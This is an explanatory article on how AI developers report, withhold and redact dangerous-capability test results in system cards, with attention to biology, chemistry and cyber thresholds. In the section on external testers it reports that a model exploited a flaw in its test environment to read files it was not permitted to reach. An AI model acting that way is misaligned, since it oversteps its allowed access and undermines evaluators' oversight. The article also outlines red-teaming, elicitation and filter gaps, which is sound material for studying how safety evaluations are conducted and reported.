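# Redacted reporting of dangerous capabilities in AI system cards, and how far it can be believed

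## What is a system card, and what does it say about dangerous capabilities?

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model, describing how the company tested the model, what risks it found and which safeguards it applied. Some developers call it a model card or a model report. Cards for leading models have grown long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model released with two levels of safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages and covers topics from coding skill to political bias. Dangerous capabilities take up a smaller part of it, chiefly the chapters on whether the model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Developers reserve the term "dangerous capabilities" for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the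 company's policy on such abilities, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

The practice goes back to a 2019 paper, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, in which Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that developers attach a short standard document to each trained model, stating its intended uses and how well it performed for different groups of people. OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, published in March 2023, extended the format to cover misuse and reported what outside experts had managed to get the model to produce.

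### System cards, risk reports and evaluators' reports

A system card describes one model at release. Its readers include journalists, safety researchers, and customers deciding whether to build on the model. Regulators also have reason to read it, because Anthropic assesses its models partly under a compliance framework written for California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice.

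A risk report covers a company's models together and comes out on its own schedule. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models and actions as of July 15 and has a section on models it had not released. It is more an argument than a record of tests. The chapter on models acting against their developer's wishes makes eight numbered claims, most of them about how likely some failure is, and then lists ways the reasoning could be wrong. The report suits readers who want to know how much risk the company as a whole is running, such as policymakers or outside reviewers. In each new system card, Anthropic explains whether the model changes the assessment in the latest risk report, so a reader of the card alone sees an update to an argument made in another document.

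Outside testers also publish their own reports, though the public usually sees their work as a few paragraphs in the developer's card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, summarises tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. An evaluator publishing under its own name chooses its own questions and dates. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes giving the same 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless, to a range of models repeatedly after their release. Most models behaved steadily between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%, a change that happened too late to appear in a card written at launch.

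### From threat model to safeguards

The dangerous-capability part of a card starts from a threat model, an account of who might do harm, how, and what currently stops them. For biology, OpenAI considers a novice trying to produce a known pathogen or toxin, and assumes that one of the main obstacles is laboratory skill, especially the kind that nobody writes down. It therefore tests whether the model can troubleshoot failed experiments. OpenAI compares each result with a reference score for that test, usually drawn from the scores of human experts. It then judges whether the model as a whole has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability that the company described in advance and that requires safeguards once reached.

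OpenAI has two thresholds in each area, High and Critical. Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, come from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for catastrophic risks.

| Threshold (biology and chemistry) | Who gets the help | What the model makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
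| OpenAI: Critical | An expert, or no person at all | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole production cycle of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
| Anthropic: CB-1 | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining, and deploying, non-novel weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic: CB-2 | A well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist | Designing and deploying a novel weapon from end to end, with the model in the specialist's place |

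High and CB-1 are similar because both concern uplift, which means how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than without it. OpenAI explicitly measures this help against the tools available in 2021. Critical and CB-2 both concern new weapons, but OpenAI's definition of Critical also covers a model that does the work alone, while Anthropic's definition of CB-2 depends on whether the model can replace one of a very small number of people.

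In cybersecurity, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems with no human involved, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

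At the High level, OpenAI requires protections against misuse before it releases a model, and security controls against theft. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, and under the 2025 text, OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified what adequate safeguards would be. For a model it treats as CB-1, Anthropic uses classifiers to screen conversations in real time, controls who may be exempted from this screening, pays people who report ways around it, and secures the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

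None of these thresholds is defined as a score. A company can report that a model got 58% on a virology exam, but the definition of CB-2 contains no percentage, so somebody has to decide what that score means. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing Anthropic's November card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the company that Claude Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but asked what higher number would have led to the opposite verdict.

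### The kinds of test

The easiest evidence to produce is an exam with a human baseline, which is the score of experts who answer the same questions. Both companies use one virology test that has 322 questions in OpenAI's version, and 36 virologists averaged 22.1%.

An uplift trial compares how people with and without the model perform on the same task. It comes closest to measuring the quantity in the High and CB-1 definitions. These trials are slow and expensive, and Anthropic sometimes omits them for models that do not advance the frontier.

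In expert red-teaming, specialists try to plan an attack using the model and then rate how much it helped. Anthropic's uplift scale runs from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). Biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. A small panel's verdict can therefore depend on who sits on it.

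In hacking challenges, the model succeeds if it breaks into vulnerable software, typically by retrieving a hidden string of characters. In simulated networks, it has to attack a mock-up of connected computers. Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-6 Astra before release, reported to OpenAI an average success rate of 100% on its network attack simulations.

Companies can test a model's hacking ability much more directly than its ability to help with biological attacks. OpenAI's staff asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser in a laboratory setting, and supervised it without giving it ideas. Astra produced a working attack in 29 hours. The version it attacked turned out to lack some production defences, but Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. No company can run the equivalent experiment with a pathogen, so biological tests use exam questions,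 written plans and predictions about harmless proteins as proxies.

### Elicitation and the rule-out claim

A model's score depends on how hard the testers tried to bring out its best performance. This work, called elicitation, uses prompts, tools, repeated attempts and sometimes extra training. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists custom training among the company's methods, used for example to make a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse harmful requests. It describes the results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because longer runs or better tools could improve performance.

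A model trained to refuse dangerous questions will score badly on a test of them, even if it knows the answers. Developers get around this by testing a "helpful-only" version that hasn't been trained to refuse, or by counting each refusal as a correct answer. The second method gives a deliberately pessimistic upper estimate of what the model can do.

Elicitation matters most when a company wants to say that a model is *not* dangerous. A rule-out claim is a claim that test results show a model is below a capability threshold. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.1 has a section headed "ASL-4 rule-out evaluations", ASL-4 being a safety level in an earlier version of Anthropic's policy. Rule-out claims are harder to support than claims that a model has a capability, because one working exploit proves that a model can write exploits, but a hundred failures may only show that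 the testers gave it poor tools.

The usual remedy is to choose a test easier than the real task, so that failing it is evidence that the model lacks the harder ability too. OpenAI applies this reasoning to a test in which the model predicts how mutations change a human protein called SHP2. The task is more constrained than designing something new, so OpenAI takes a low score as a sign of limited ability at the Critical level. Anthropic calls its own tests of this type "necessary but insufficient" indicators of design ability, so a high score on one would not show that a model had crossed CB-2.

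Sometimes a company can neither rule out a capability nor demonstrate it. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice. Anthropic says it has "conservatively treated" several models as having CB-1 capabilities. In a card, "treated as" therefore refers to a decision about safeguards, which is a weaker claim than a finding about the model. OpenAI was similarly uncertain about cyber capabilities in 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities, having rated its previous models no higher than High. In the Astra card, it went further and stated that the model meets the threshold.

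### A biology verdict, step by step

The biology section of the GPT-6 Astra card, published on September 3, 2026, describes four tests of laboratory troubleshooting and tacit knowledge that OpenAI ran for the High threshold. For three of them, the expert baseline is roughly the score that only the top fifth of experts reach. For the tacit-knowledge test, it is the score experts get as a group when their most common answer to each question counts as the group's answer.

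| Test | Mark | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, some questions with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors planted in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts Astra as above the mark on three of the four tests, but the tacit-knowledge result is above it only after the adjustment for refusals. Readers cannot check which of those questions Astra refused, because OpenAI keeps them unpublished so that models do not learn them in training. OpenAI thinks that this test and the one on unpublished protocols may be saturated, meaning too easy to tell strong models apart, and may retire both. From these results, it concludes that it should treat Astra as High as a precaution, but says that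 laboratory uplift studies could still change this classification.

For the Critical threshold, the company used four prediction tasks built on unpublished experimental data, and Astra missed the mark on every one:

- On whether altered virus shells used in gene therapy would assemble properly, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results, against a mark of 0.600.
- On the SHP2 protein it scored 0.40, against 0.60.
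- On which bat coronaviruses would enter cells carrying receptors from various mammals, a helpful-only version scored 0.45, against 0.75.
- On the evolution of viruses that infect bacteria, where lower is better, the helpful-only version scored 12.58, against 9.40.

OpenAI concluded that Astra need not be treated as Critical and kept the High safeguards in place.

That conclusion depends largely on the marks, which are uncertain. OpenAI says that it had difficulty setting them for the three newest tasks, and it chose preliminary figures after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It also names both creative ideation and pathogen design as bottlenecks to new weapons, but all four tasks concern design. Astra is far enough from the mark on three of the four tasks that a modest error in the mark would not change the outcome, but a smaller error could change it on the virus-shell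 task.

Three weeks later, Anthropic reached a similar verdict by a different method. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as CB-1 but not CB-2, on the grounds that it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept that model out of CB-2. Those weaknesses, which Anthropic had described on September 1, included few original ideas, poor strategic judgement and errors that only an expert would catch. Anthropic had identified them largely from human testers' reports, so the Opus 5.5 verdict depends more on a comparison with an earlier judgement than on any single score. Anthropic still gave Opus 5.5 the expanded biological safeguards it had already applied to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

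## What do developers leave out, and in what forms?

The Astra card gives scores for eight biology tests, but readers cannot see the questions behind the tacit-knowledge test. This gap is easy to notice because OpenAI mentions it. Other gaps are much harder to spot, and in the extreme case a company publishes no card at all. Readers can only ask about missing information, or allow for it, if they know it is missing.

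### Marked redactions

In a marked redaction, the developer removes a passage and leaves a sign in its place, such as the familiar black bar. Anthropic marks the redactions in its risk reports, and the Mythos 5.1 card links to a file named "Redacted Risk Report August 2026". The marks let readers see which step of an argument has lost some of its support.

A developer can withhold findings by summarizing them instead of blacking them out. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, does this in a passage quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). OpenAI gave two experts in pandemic science a "railfree" version of GPT-6.2 Astra, meaning one without the usual safeguards. The experts tried to draw out non-public, sensitive information about existing and new biological threats, using short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialist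 knowledge looking for a dangerous idea to pursue. They worked in a secure environment and shared no details outside the testing group. OpenAI says that publishing specific findings could draw attention to harmful insights, so it reports only the experts' overall verdict that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats.

Readers therefore know that the exercise took place, how the experts ran it, why the findings are missing and roughly what the result was, but not how many ideas the model produced or whether any of them worried the experts. The choice of prompts also limits the verdict, because a model that does badly with minimal prompting might do better if the same two experts prompted it more intensively. This matters because OpenAI's definition of Critical includes a model that helps an expert.

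Developers can also remove material after publication. Six days after releasing the Astra card, OpenAI removed a chart from the section on models that reason about how they will be graded. It recorded the removal in the card's change log and gave the reason as "to reduce confusion". Without the log, only someone who had kept the first version could have known that the chart had been removed.

### Scores without the questions

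Developers often publish a score and keep the test items private. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) reports a test of refusals on several thousand harmful prompts in six languages, in which a second model judged whether Grok had helped. The reported violation rate was 0.00, but the prompts belong to an internal dataset, so outsiders can't tell whether they were subtle or crude and have to take the score on trust. The rate was 0.30 on AgentHarm, a published benchmark whose tasks outsiders can examine, and which tests whether a model will carry out malicious tasks such as fraud. The gap does not show that the private prompts were easy, because they test chat responses while AgentHarm tests actions.

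Some tests only work if their contents stay private. In OpenAI's Bio-Probe, one of the newer tests that Turner describes, the model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that the result will support a given hypothesis. The answers come from 21 experiments that seven academics ran in 2025 or 2026 and have not yet made public, so they should not be in the model's training data. With so few experiments, a handful of odd ones could move the average, and readers cannot check for them because the experiments are private.

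Readers can't always tell from a test's name which version was used. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on that model's launch, lists a score of 100.0% on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench, followed by 39.0% on a version labelled "June-August 2026". Anyone who saw only "ExploitBench: 100%" would reasonably conclude that the model had mastered the benchmark.

### Words in place of a score

A qualitative summary describes a result in words and leaves out the number. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI reports that its input filter, which blocks dangerous requests before they reach the model, "refuses almost all direct requests about restricted chemical and biological knowledge". The accompanying table gives figures for refusal tests, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a refusal) and hidden malicious instructions, but not for the filter. "Almost all" could mean 95% or 99.9%, and the difference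 matters if an attacker keeps trying, because one request in 20 gets through at the first rate and one in 1,000 at the second.

When a developer gives a qualitative summary, it is useful to ask whether the testers produced a figure at all, because sometimes they did not. The pandemic experts who examined GPT-6.2 Astra gave a judgement, and turning it into a score would have made it look more precise without adding information. By contrast, xAI's claim about its filter refers to "almost all" requests, which implies that somebody counted, or at least could have.

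Developers also include summaries that accompany fuller accounts instead of replacing them. In the opening pages of the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic describes the model as meeting or exceeding its predecessor's performance on cyber tests. That summary has little detail, but the card later gives each of four cyber tests its own section.

### Scores without a threshold or a number of attempts

A score means little unless readers know which score would have changed the developer's decision. xAI reports that Grok 4.20 scored 91% on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for weapons, against 61% for the human baseline. It also says the model has safeguards "appropriate for its capability threshold". xAI does not give a value for that threshold in the card, so readers cannot tell whether 91% is above it, below it or irrelevant to it. Overall, xAI concludes that, with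 safeguards, Grok 4.20 is not significantly riskier than earlier generations of models.

OpenAI handled a similar gap more openly in the GPT-6.2 card. An outside group, Sequitur Research, measured how much of a laboratory workflow the model could carry out alone in a simulation. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, design checks on its own results, operate instruments and recover from mistakes, all without guidance once a run had started. The task would take weeks in a real laboratory. In a passage that Turner quotes, OpenAI states that it does "not yet have an indicative threshold" for worrying performance. Neither card gives readers a threshold, but readers of OpenAI's know that the company has none, so they can set the result aside when they weigh the verdict.

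The number of attempts is another detail that changes what a score means. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. noze reports that Astra's success rate on it was 88.0% on the first attempt and 99.2% within four, compared with 55.9% and 68.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Readers given only the first-attempt success rate could not work out the four-attempt rate. If every task were equally hard and each attempt were independent, a model with a first-attempt success rate of *p* would solve a share of 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴ within four attempts. For Sol, this gives about 96%, but the actual figure is 68.7%, evidently because Sol fails some tasks repeatedly. An attacker can usually try more than once, so the success rate over repeated attempts is often more relevant.

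### Other people's findings, in the developer's words

OpenAI's Astra card has two sections on the findings of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and one on those of Apollo Research, a safety lab. Anthropic writes in the opening summary of its Mythos 5.1 card that testing by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, "produced findings consistent with this assessment". The card's later section on external testing is about two pages long.

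This form of withholding is hard to judge from outside because the text looks complete. A developer can report a tester's conclusion accurately but leave out the tester's doubts, or a recommendation the company did not follow. It may also add its own judgements. For example, Anthropic reports an external partner's observation that Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach, then adds its own rating of the incident as low in severity.

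Readers can compare the developer's account with the tester's if the tester publishes one. SecureBio published its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), but not until December 2, fifteen days after the model's release, when most readers had already finished with the system card.

xAI gives much less. It states that third-party evaluators received an early version of Grok 4.20, tested its refusals with a focus on catastrophic risk, and audited it for deceptive behaviour. It does not name the evaluators or report what they found. The evaluators also worked on an early version, while xAI's own results are mostly for the final one.

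### Unmarked omissions

An unmarked omission is relevant information that a developer leaves out of the document without saying so. Grok 4.20 runs either as a single agent or as several agents working together. In the section on honesty, xAI explains that it gives no multi-agent result because the test requires changes to the model's instructions that would interfere with those of the individual agents. In the section on weapons and hacking, it gives only single-agent results and does not explain why. A reader can notice this because xAI says near the start of the card that it tests in single-agent mode unless it states otherwise. But the card does not show whether several agents together would do better on the hacking test, or whether xAI tried it.

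xAI concludes that Grok 4.20 does not substantially increase cyber risk because it "does not exceed the current frontier of capabilities" on CyBench, a set of hacking challenges. Grok 4.20 solved 53% of the challenges, up from 43% for Grok 4, but the card gives no score for any other company's model, so readers have to find out for themselves where the frontier was. xAI also reports a rise from 79% to 91% on a test of cyber knowledge but does not mention that test in the written discussion.

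Readers usually find unmarked omissions by comparing documents. The July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared seven companies. For biology and chemistry, the institute credited Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 with a high level of detail and at least ten evaluations, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a moderate level of detail. Its entry for DeepSeek's R1 was "None". Someone reading only DeepSeek's documents would have found no redaction marks or notes saying that results were missing.

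A comparison like this covers only what at least one company chose to report, so it would miss a kind of test that every developer ran and none mentioned.

### Late and missing cards

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model, ahead on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". On April 9, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had still not published a safety report for the model. Critics accused the company of breaking promises it had made at a White House meeting in 2023 and an international summit in 2024. Google later published the report, and by July the Future of Life Institute had recorded numerical results for the model.

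A system card published late may end up as complete as one published on time, but until it appears, people use the model with no published account of its dangers. The omission is also selective if the company has already published the model's results on ordinary benchmarks. Outsiders can see that the card is missing, but they can't tell whether the tests are unfinished, the results are unfavourable, or the write-up is still being edited.

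Sometimes the missing information is in another document. Google DeepMind says its model cards contain summaries and directs readers to its safety reports for full evaluation results, so a reader who sees only the card will think that Google discloses less than it does. OpenAI documented two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in an appendix that it added to the Astra card on September 22, instead of giving them separate cards.

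### The companies compared

The table below compares recent reporting by four developers. Anthropic's entry is for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced newer models on November 9. Their system card appears to keep the same structure, since Mowshowitz places biology, METR's report and cyber under the same section numbers. Google's entry is for two models that came before its current Gemini 4.

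| Developer and model | Biology | Chemistry | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 | For Astra, eight named tests, each with a score and a mark; expert baselines for the four High-level tests; summary of SecureBio's tests | Verdict shared with biology; no heading for chemical tests in the GPT-6.2 card | For Astra, named tests with scores, including one-attempt and four-attempt results on SRE-Bench; threshold defined in words; summary of Irregular's tests |
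| Anthropic: Mythos 5.1 | Expert ratings on a scale of 0 to 4; automated tests for both CB-1 and CB-2; thresholds defined in words | Expert ratings; no automated tests listed; thresholds shared with biology | Four named tests, in a chapter separate from the CB-1 and CB-2 assessments |
| Google: Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro | One risk domain for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Same domain as biology | For 3.1 Pro, alert threshold reached but critical level not reached |
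| xAI: Grok 4.20 | Five named tests with scores and human baselines; no sample items, number of attempts, threshold value or outside results | One named test with a score and a human baseline; otherwise the same gaps | Two named tests with scores; no human baseline; otherwise the same gaps |

xAI's card is eight pages long, which makes it easy to check item by item. It includes a sample question from a test of flattery (about the chemical elements in sodium bicarbonate) but none from the tests of weapons knowledge. xAI describes those as public benchmarks, so a determined reader can look for the questions elsewhere.

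The short Grok 4.20 card shows why printed numbers are useful. xAI writes that the model performs worse than the human baseline on CloningScenarios, a test of reasoning about genetic cloning, but its own table shows Grok at 67% and the baseline at 60%. Either the statement or the table must be wrong, and readers can see this only because xAI printed both figures.

The main difficulty with Google's reporting is separating the domains. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as one domain, and the April 2026 version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* still does. Cyber has its own levels. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a page from an archive of company policies, Google disclosed that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyber but not the critical level. Two thresholds place a model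 more precisely than one would, but the result alone doesn't show how close the model came to the critical level.

OpenAI's newest card does include biology scores for both the High and Critical thresholds. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) could therefore compare the new model with the previous one, and found that it scored slightly lower on the High-level tests and slightly higher overall on the Critical-level tests. Mowshowitz doubted that the new model had reached Critical in biology but was not certain.

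### Does chemistry get less than biology?

Of the three domains, chemistry is reported in the least detail. According to the contents list of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 card, human-run evaluations of biology and chemistry share about two pages. The automated tests that follow, all of them biological, take up about eleven, and the cyber capability tests take up about six. Page counts are a crude measure, since a large chart can fill a page without adding much, but the difference here is wide.

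OpenAI's cards show the same pattern. In the GPT-6.2 card's section on "Biological and Chemical Capabilities", two headings refer to the High and Critical *biological* tests and none refers to chemical tests. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a model aimed at life-science research, lists eight tests under "Biological and Chemical", all of which concern biology. xAI used five biology tests and one chemistry test, and explained that biological weapons probably have the greatest potential scale of harm. The imbalance is at least a year old. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed ten evaluations for Claude Opus 4 under biology and chemistry, and none of their names mentions chemistry.

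Anthropic and OpenAI do measure chemistry skills that have beneficial uses. Anthropic's card reports an organic chemistry benchmark in its chapter on general capabilities and presents the model's strength in the subject as an achievement. The GPT-Rosalind-6 addendum has a section on medicinal chemistry under "Beneficial Capability Evaluations". A reader can therefore learn that a model is good at chemistry but find little about how much that skill would help someone make a chemical weapon.

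Some cards do report on chemistry separately. Anthropic's card for another model, which it compares with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, has its own section on chemical risk evaluations. Where a card reports little chemical testing, the company may still have run tests and left them out. CB-1 and OpenAI's High threshold each cover chemical and biological weapons together. If the biology results are enough to trigger the safeguards, the developer doesn't need to establish whether chemistry alone would have triggered them, and readers of the combined verdict cannot tell, whether or not chemical tests were run.

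Cyber reports include plenty of scores but often leave unclear how a skilled human would have done on the same tasks. xAI's table, for example, has a dash in the human column for both of its cyber tests. Developers can describe their cyber testing methods in some detail. One cyber entry in the Future of Life Institute's November edition of *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records eight challenges covering four skills, from reconnaissance to operational security, along with the programming tools available to the model.

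### Why a document with redactions may disclose more

Suppose a company runs 20 tests relevant to a dangerous capability. It publishes the results of 12 and marks 3 more as withheld, so readers don't know about the other 5. A second company also runs 20 tests, publishes the results of 6 and doesn't mention the rest. Its system card has no redactions but hides 14 tests, so a reader who compared the companies by counting redactions would wrongly conclude that the second was more open.

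OpenAI could have left the exercise with the two pandemic experts out of the GPT-6.2 card. The card would then have had one fewer visible gap, but readers would have lost the description of the method, the reason for secrecy and the experts' verdict, and would not have known to ask what the experts found. Because the passage is there, an external reviewer with private access can request the report on the exercise and say whether the published sentence summarizes it fairly.

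This argument has limits because real readers, unlike those in the example, almost never know how many tests each company ran. A document without redactions may come from a company that published everything it had. The number of redactions also doesn't show how important the hidden information is. Three redactions could cover the names of laboratory suppliers, or the only results that contradict the conclusion.

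A company can also mark some of its omissions and not others. xAI's explanation for the missing multi-agent honesty result is helpful, but it may lead readers to assume that the company would have explained any other gaps. In the same card, xAI omits the multi-agent results for weapons and hacking without comment. Marks are therefore most informative when a developer commits to marking every removal of a given kind, because readers can only then take an unmarked page to mean that the company removed nothing of that kind.

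## Why are results withheld, and what can a reader infer from that?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to disclose every redaction in the public version of a risk report and to try to give a brief reason for it, although Anthropic warns that the reason will often be "very high-level". This commitment does not cover system cards, where most test results appear. At least part of it is recent, because the August report lists "Redaction scope and transparency" among the changes to the policy since February. Version 3.4, which contains these rules, was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on December 2.

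A reader can infer very little from a redaction without a stated reason. In the contents list of its February risk report, Anthropic lists one entry only as "Appendix redacted". The entry falls between appendices on levels of protection and the security of model weights, so a reader can guess its subject but not confirm it.

### The reasons developers give

Anthropic's policy lists four reasons for redaction: legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. It says the reasons "include but are not limited to" these, so the company may also redact for other reasons.

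Most readers will expect results to be withheld for public safety. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) removed text that it expected would "directly increase risks related to misuse", and METR (2025), which saw the full text, found that the stated reasons justified the redactions on balance. Publishing could give an attacker something usable, such as a way past a filter. It could also alert people that a model is good at something they had not thought to ask about, which biosecurity specialists call an attention hazard. OpenAI gave this kind of reason for summarising the findings of its two pandemic experts. Outsiders find such a reason hard to assess, because almost any report of a high score might attract somebody's attention.

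Developers also withhold tests to keep them out of training data, as OpenAI does with its tacit-knowledge questions. At Anthropic, some evaluations did get into training data after a mechanism for excluding them failed repeatedly, according to a review described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic had its own model, Claude, carry out the review, which covered part of the August risk report, before publication. But this reason justifies withholding only the contents of a test, because a model cannot cheat by learning how many questions there were or what an earlier model scored.

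Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing power and training information as examples of commercial secrets. In its February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic redacted commercially sensitive information only where "any commensurate public benefit" did not justify revealing it, the same test it had used in the 2025 pilot. The current policy's clause on intellectual property has no such condition, but the policy does include a general aim of minimising redactions, and Anthropic asks outside reviewers to judge whether the balance is reasonable.

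Commercial and safety reasons can be hard to separate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Faster competitors would hurt Anthropic's business, but Anthropic also regards very rapid AI progress as dangerous, because other threats could then develop before anyone had prepared for them. The stated aim is consistent with both motives, so a reader can't tell how much each one mattered.

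Operational security covers information about the developer's defences, such as which traffic its filters screen and where they fail. The case for keeping this secret usually weakens with time. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's blocking filters for biological weapons did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors rate and converse with models, between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic described the gap in August, after closing it. If it had known of the gap in February and published the same description then, attackers could have learned that working as contractors on these platforms would let them use the models without these filters.

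Finally, a developer may not be free to publish. Anthropic's policy mentions export controls, national security restrictions and contracts with third parties, and some AI statutes contain their own grounds for redaction. A reader can infer little about the developer's motives from a legal prohibition, but somewhat more from a contract, because the developer agreed to it and may have found the secrecy convenient.

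### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

The most detailed public attempt to sort these cases for biology is *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It divides the information from a biology evaluation into three tiers, according to who should receive it. Information goes to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that this is safe. The tiers are non-binding, and the Forum presents them as preliminary thinking among its members.

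| Tier | Audience | Items with a fixed tier | Items whose tier may change with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Public | Everyone | Research question; scientific domain; outline of methods; methods and results for public benchmarks; participants' backgrounds; limitations | Models tested; example tasks; method of analysis; main findings |
| 2: Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key vendors, third-party facilitators | Detailed test methods | Full threat models; detailed interpretation of results; enhancements made to the model |
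| 3: Private | The developer and others responsible for safeguards, including government agencies where appropriate | Specifics of training data; private datasets | Specific vulnerabilities |

Tier 1 reporting includes more than many cards provide. A report on a benchmark should include one example question, with any hazardous detail, such as the name of the virus, removed. It should also give the model's accuracy and a general level of risk, both before and after safeguards. A report on a study with human participants should state how they performed and how much experience they had with biology and with the model. The limitations the Forum mentions include statistical power, meaning whether a study was large enough to detect the effect being studied.

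The second tier contains material that other specialists need to criticise or repeat a test. One entry, "enhancements", is contentious. It covers much of elicitation, which matters most for rule-out claims, yet the Forum keeps the details from the public on the grounds that they could draw attention to dangerous capabilities and help people misuse models. Many of the experts it consulted wanted these details in Tier 1, but there was not enough agreement. As a compromise, the Forum suggests that developers publish the number of hours they spent, or general principles such as whether the model had tools.

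Tier 3 is for information too risky to share even within trusted networks. A specific method for making a particular model produce hazardous material should go only to those who can act on it, such as the developer, the evaluator and national security bodies. It can circulate more widely once the developer has fixed the problem, or after a set period (the Forum's example is 12 months). Developers may still want to announce that they excluded some kinds of training data, such as virology.

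Governments receive Tier 2 material alongside rival companies and academics, rather than having a tier of their own. Some agencies also receive Tier 3 material if they have a role in managing the risk. A company that follows the scheme could therefore share more about its threat model with a competitor than with the public, and tell a security agency about a weakness that it hides from the competitor.

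The last column of the table matters most for interpreting omissions, because eight of the 18 items in the scheme can change tier depending on what the evaluation finds. If a test shows that a model has crossed a capability threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only something like the overall level of risk. It also reports that some experts want a developer to disclose more in every category when it claims its model *cannot* do something. Outsiders need that evidence to check the claim, and the evidence is less hazardous if the capability really is absent.

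### Which reason fits which item

A developer that cites safety or commercial secrecy to withhold a whole section of a system card may have a good reason to withhold only part of it.

A test score gives an attacker no instructions and a model nothing to memorise. Commercial secrecy is an awkward reason to withhold it, because companies advertise their scores on other tests. Publishing the score could draw attention to a dangerous capability (an attention hazard), but it adds little attention if the developer has already announced that the model is High or CB-1. The case for withholding is stronger when a test shows unexpected strength in one narrow skill that the overall verdict does not mention.

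The sample size, meaning the number of questions, experts or attempts behind a result, is the hardest item to justify withholding. It is hard to see how an attacker would use the fact that 12 biologists took part rather than 40. A contract with an outside tester might forbid disclosure, though a developer could negotiate that. When a card omits the number, haste is often a more plausible explanation than any danger in publishing it, but a developer with a very small sample also has an obvious motive to leave it out.

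A threshold is much less sensitive than the full reasoning behind it, which may describe an attack in detail and which the Forum would restrict to trusted networks. A developer could argue that publishing the threshold would tempt people to train models to score just below it, but the people best placed to do that are the developer's own staff, who already know the figure. Sometimes there is no threshold to withhold, as OpenAI admitted was the case for the simulated laboratory test.

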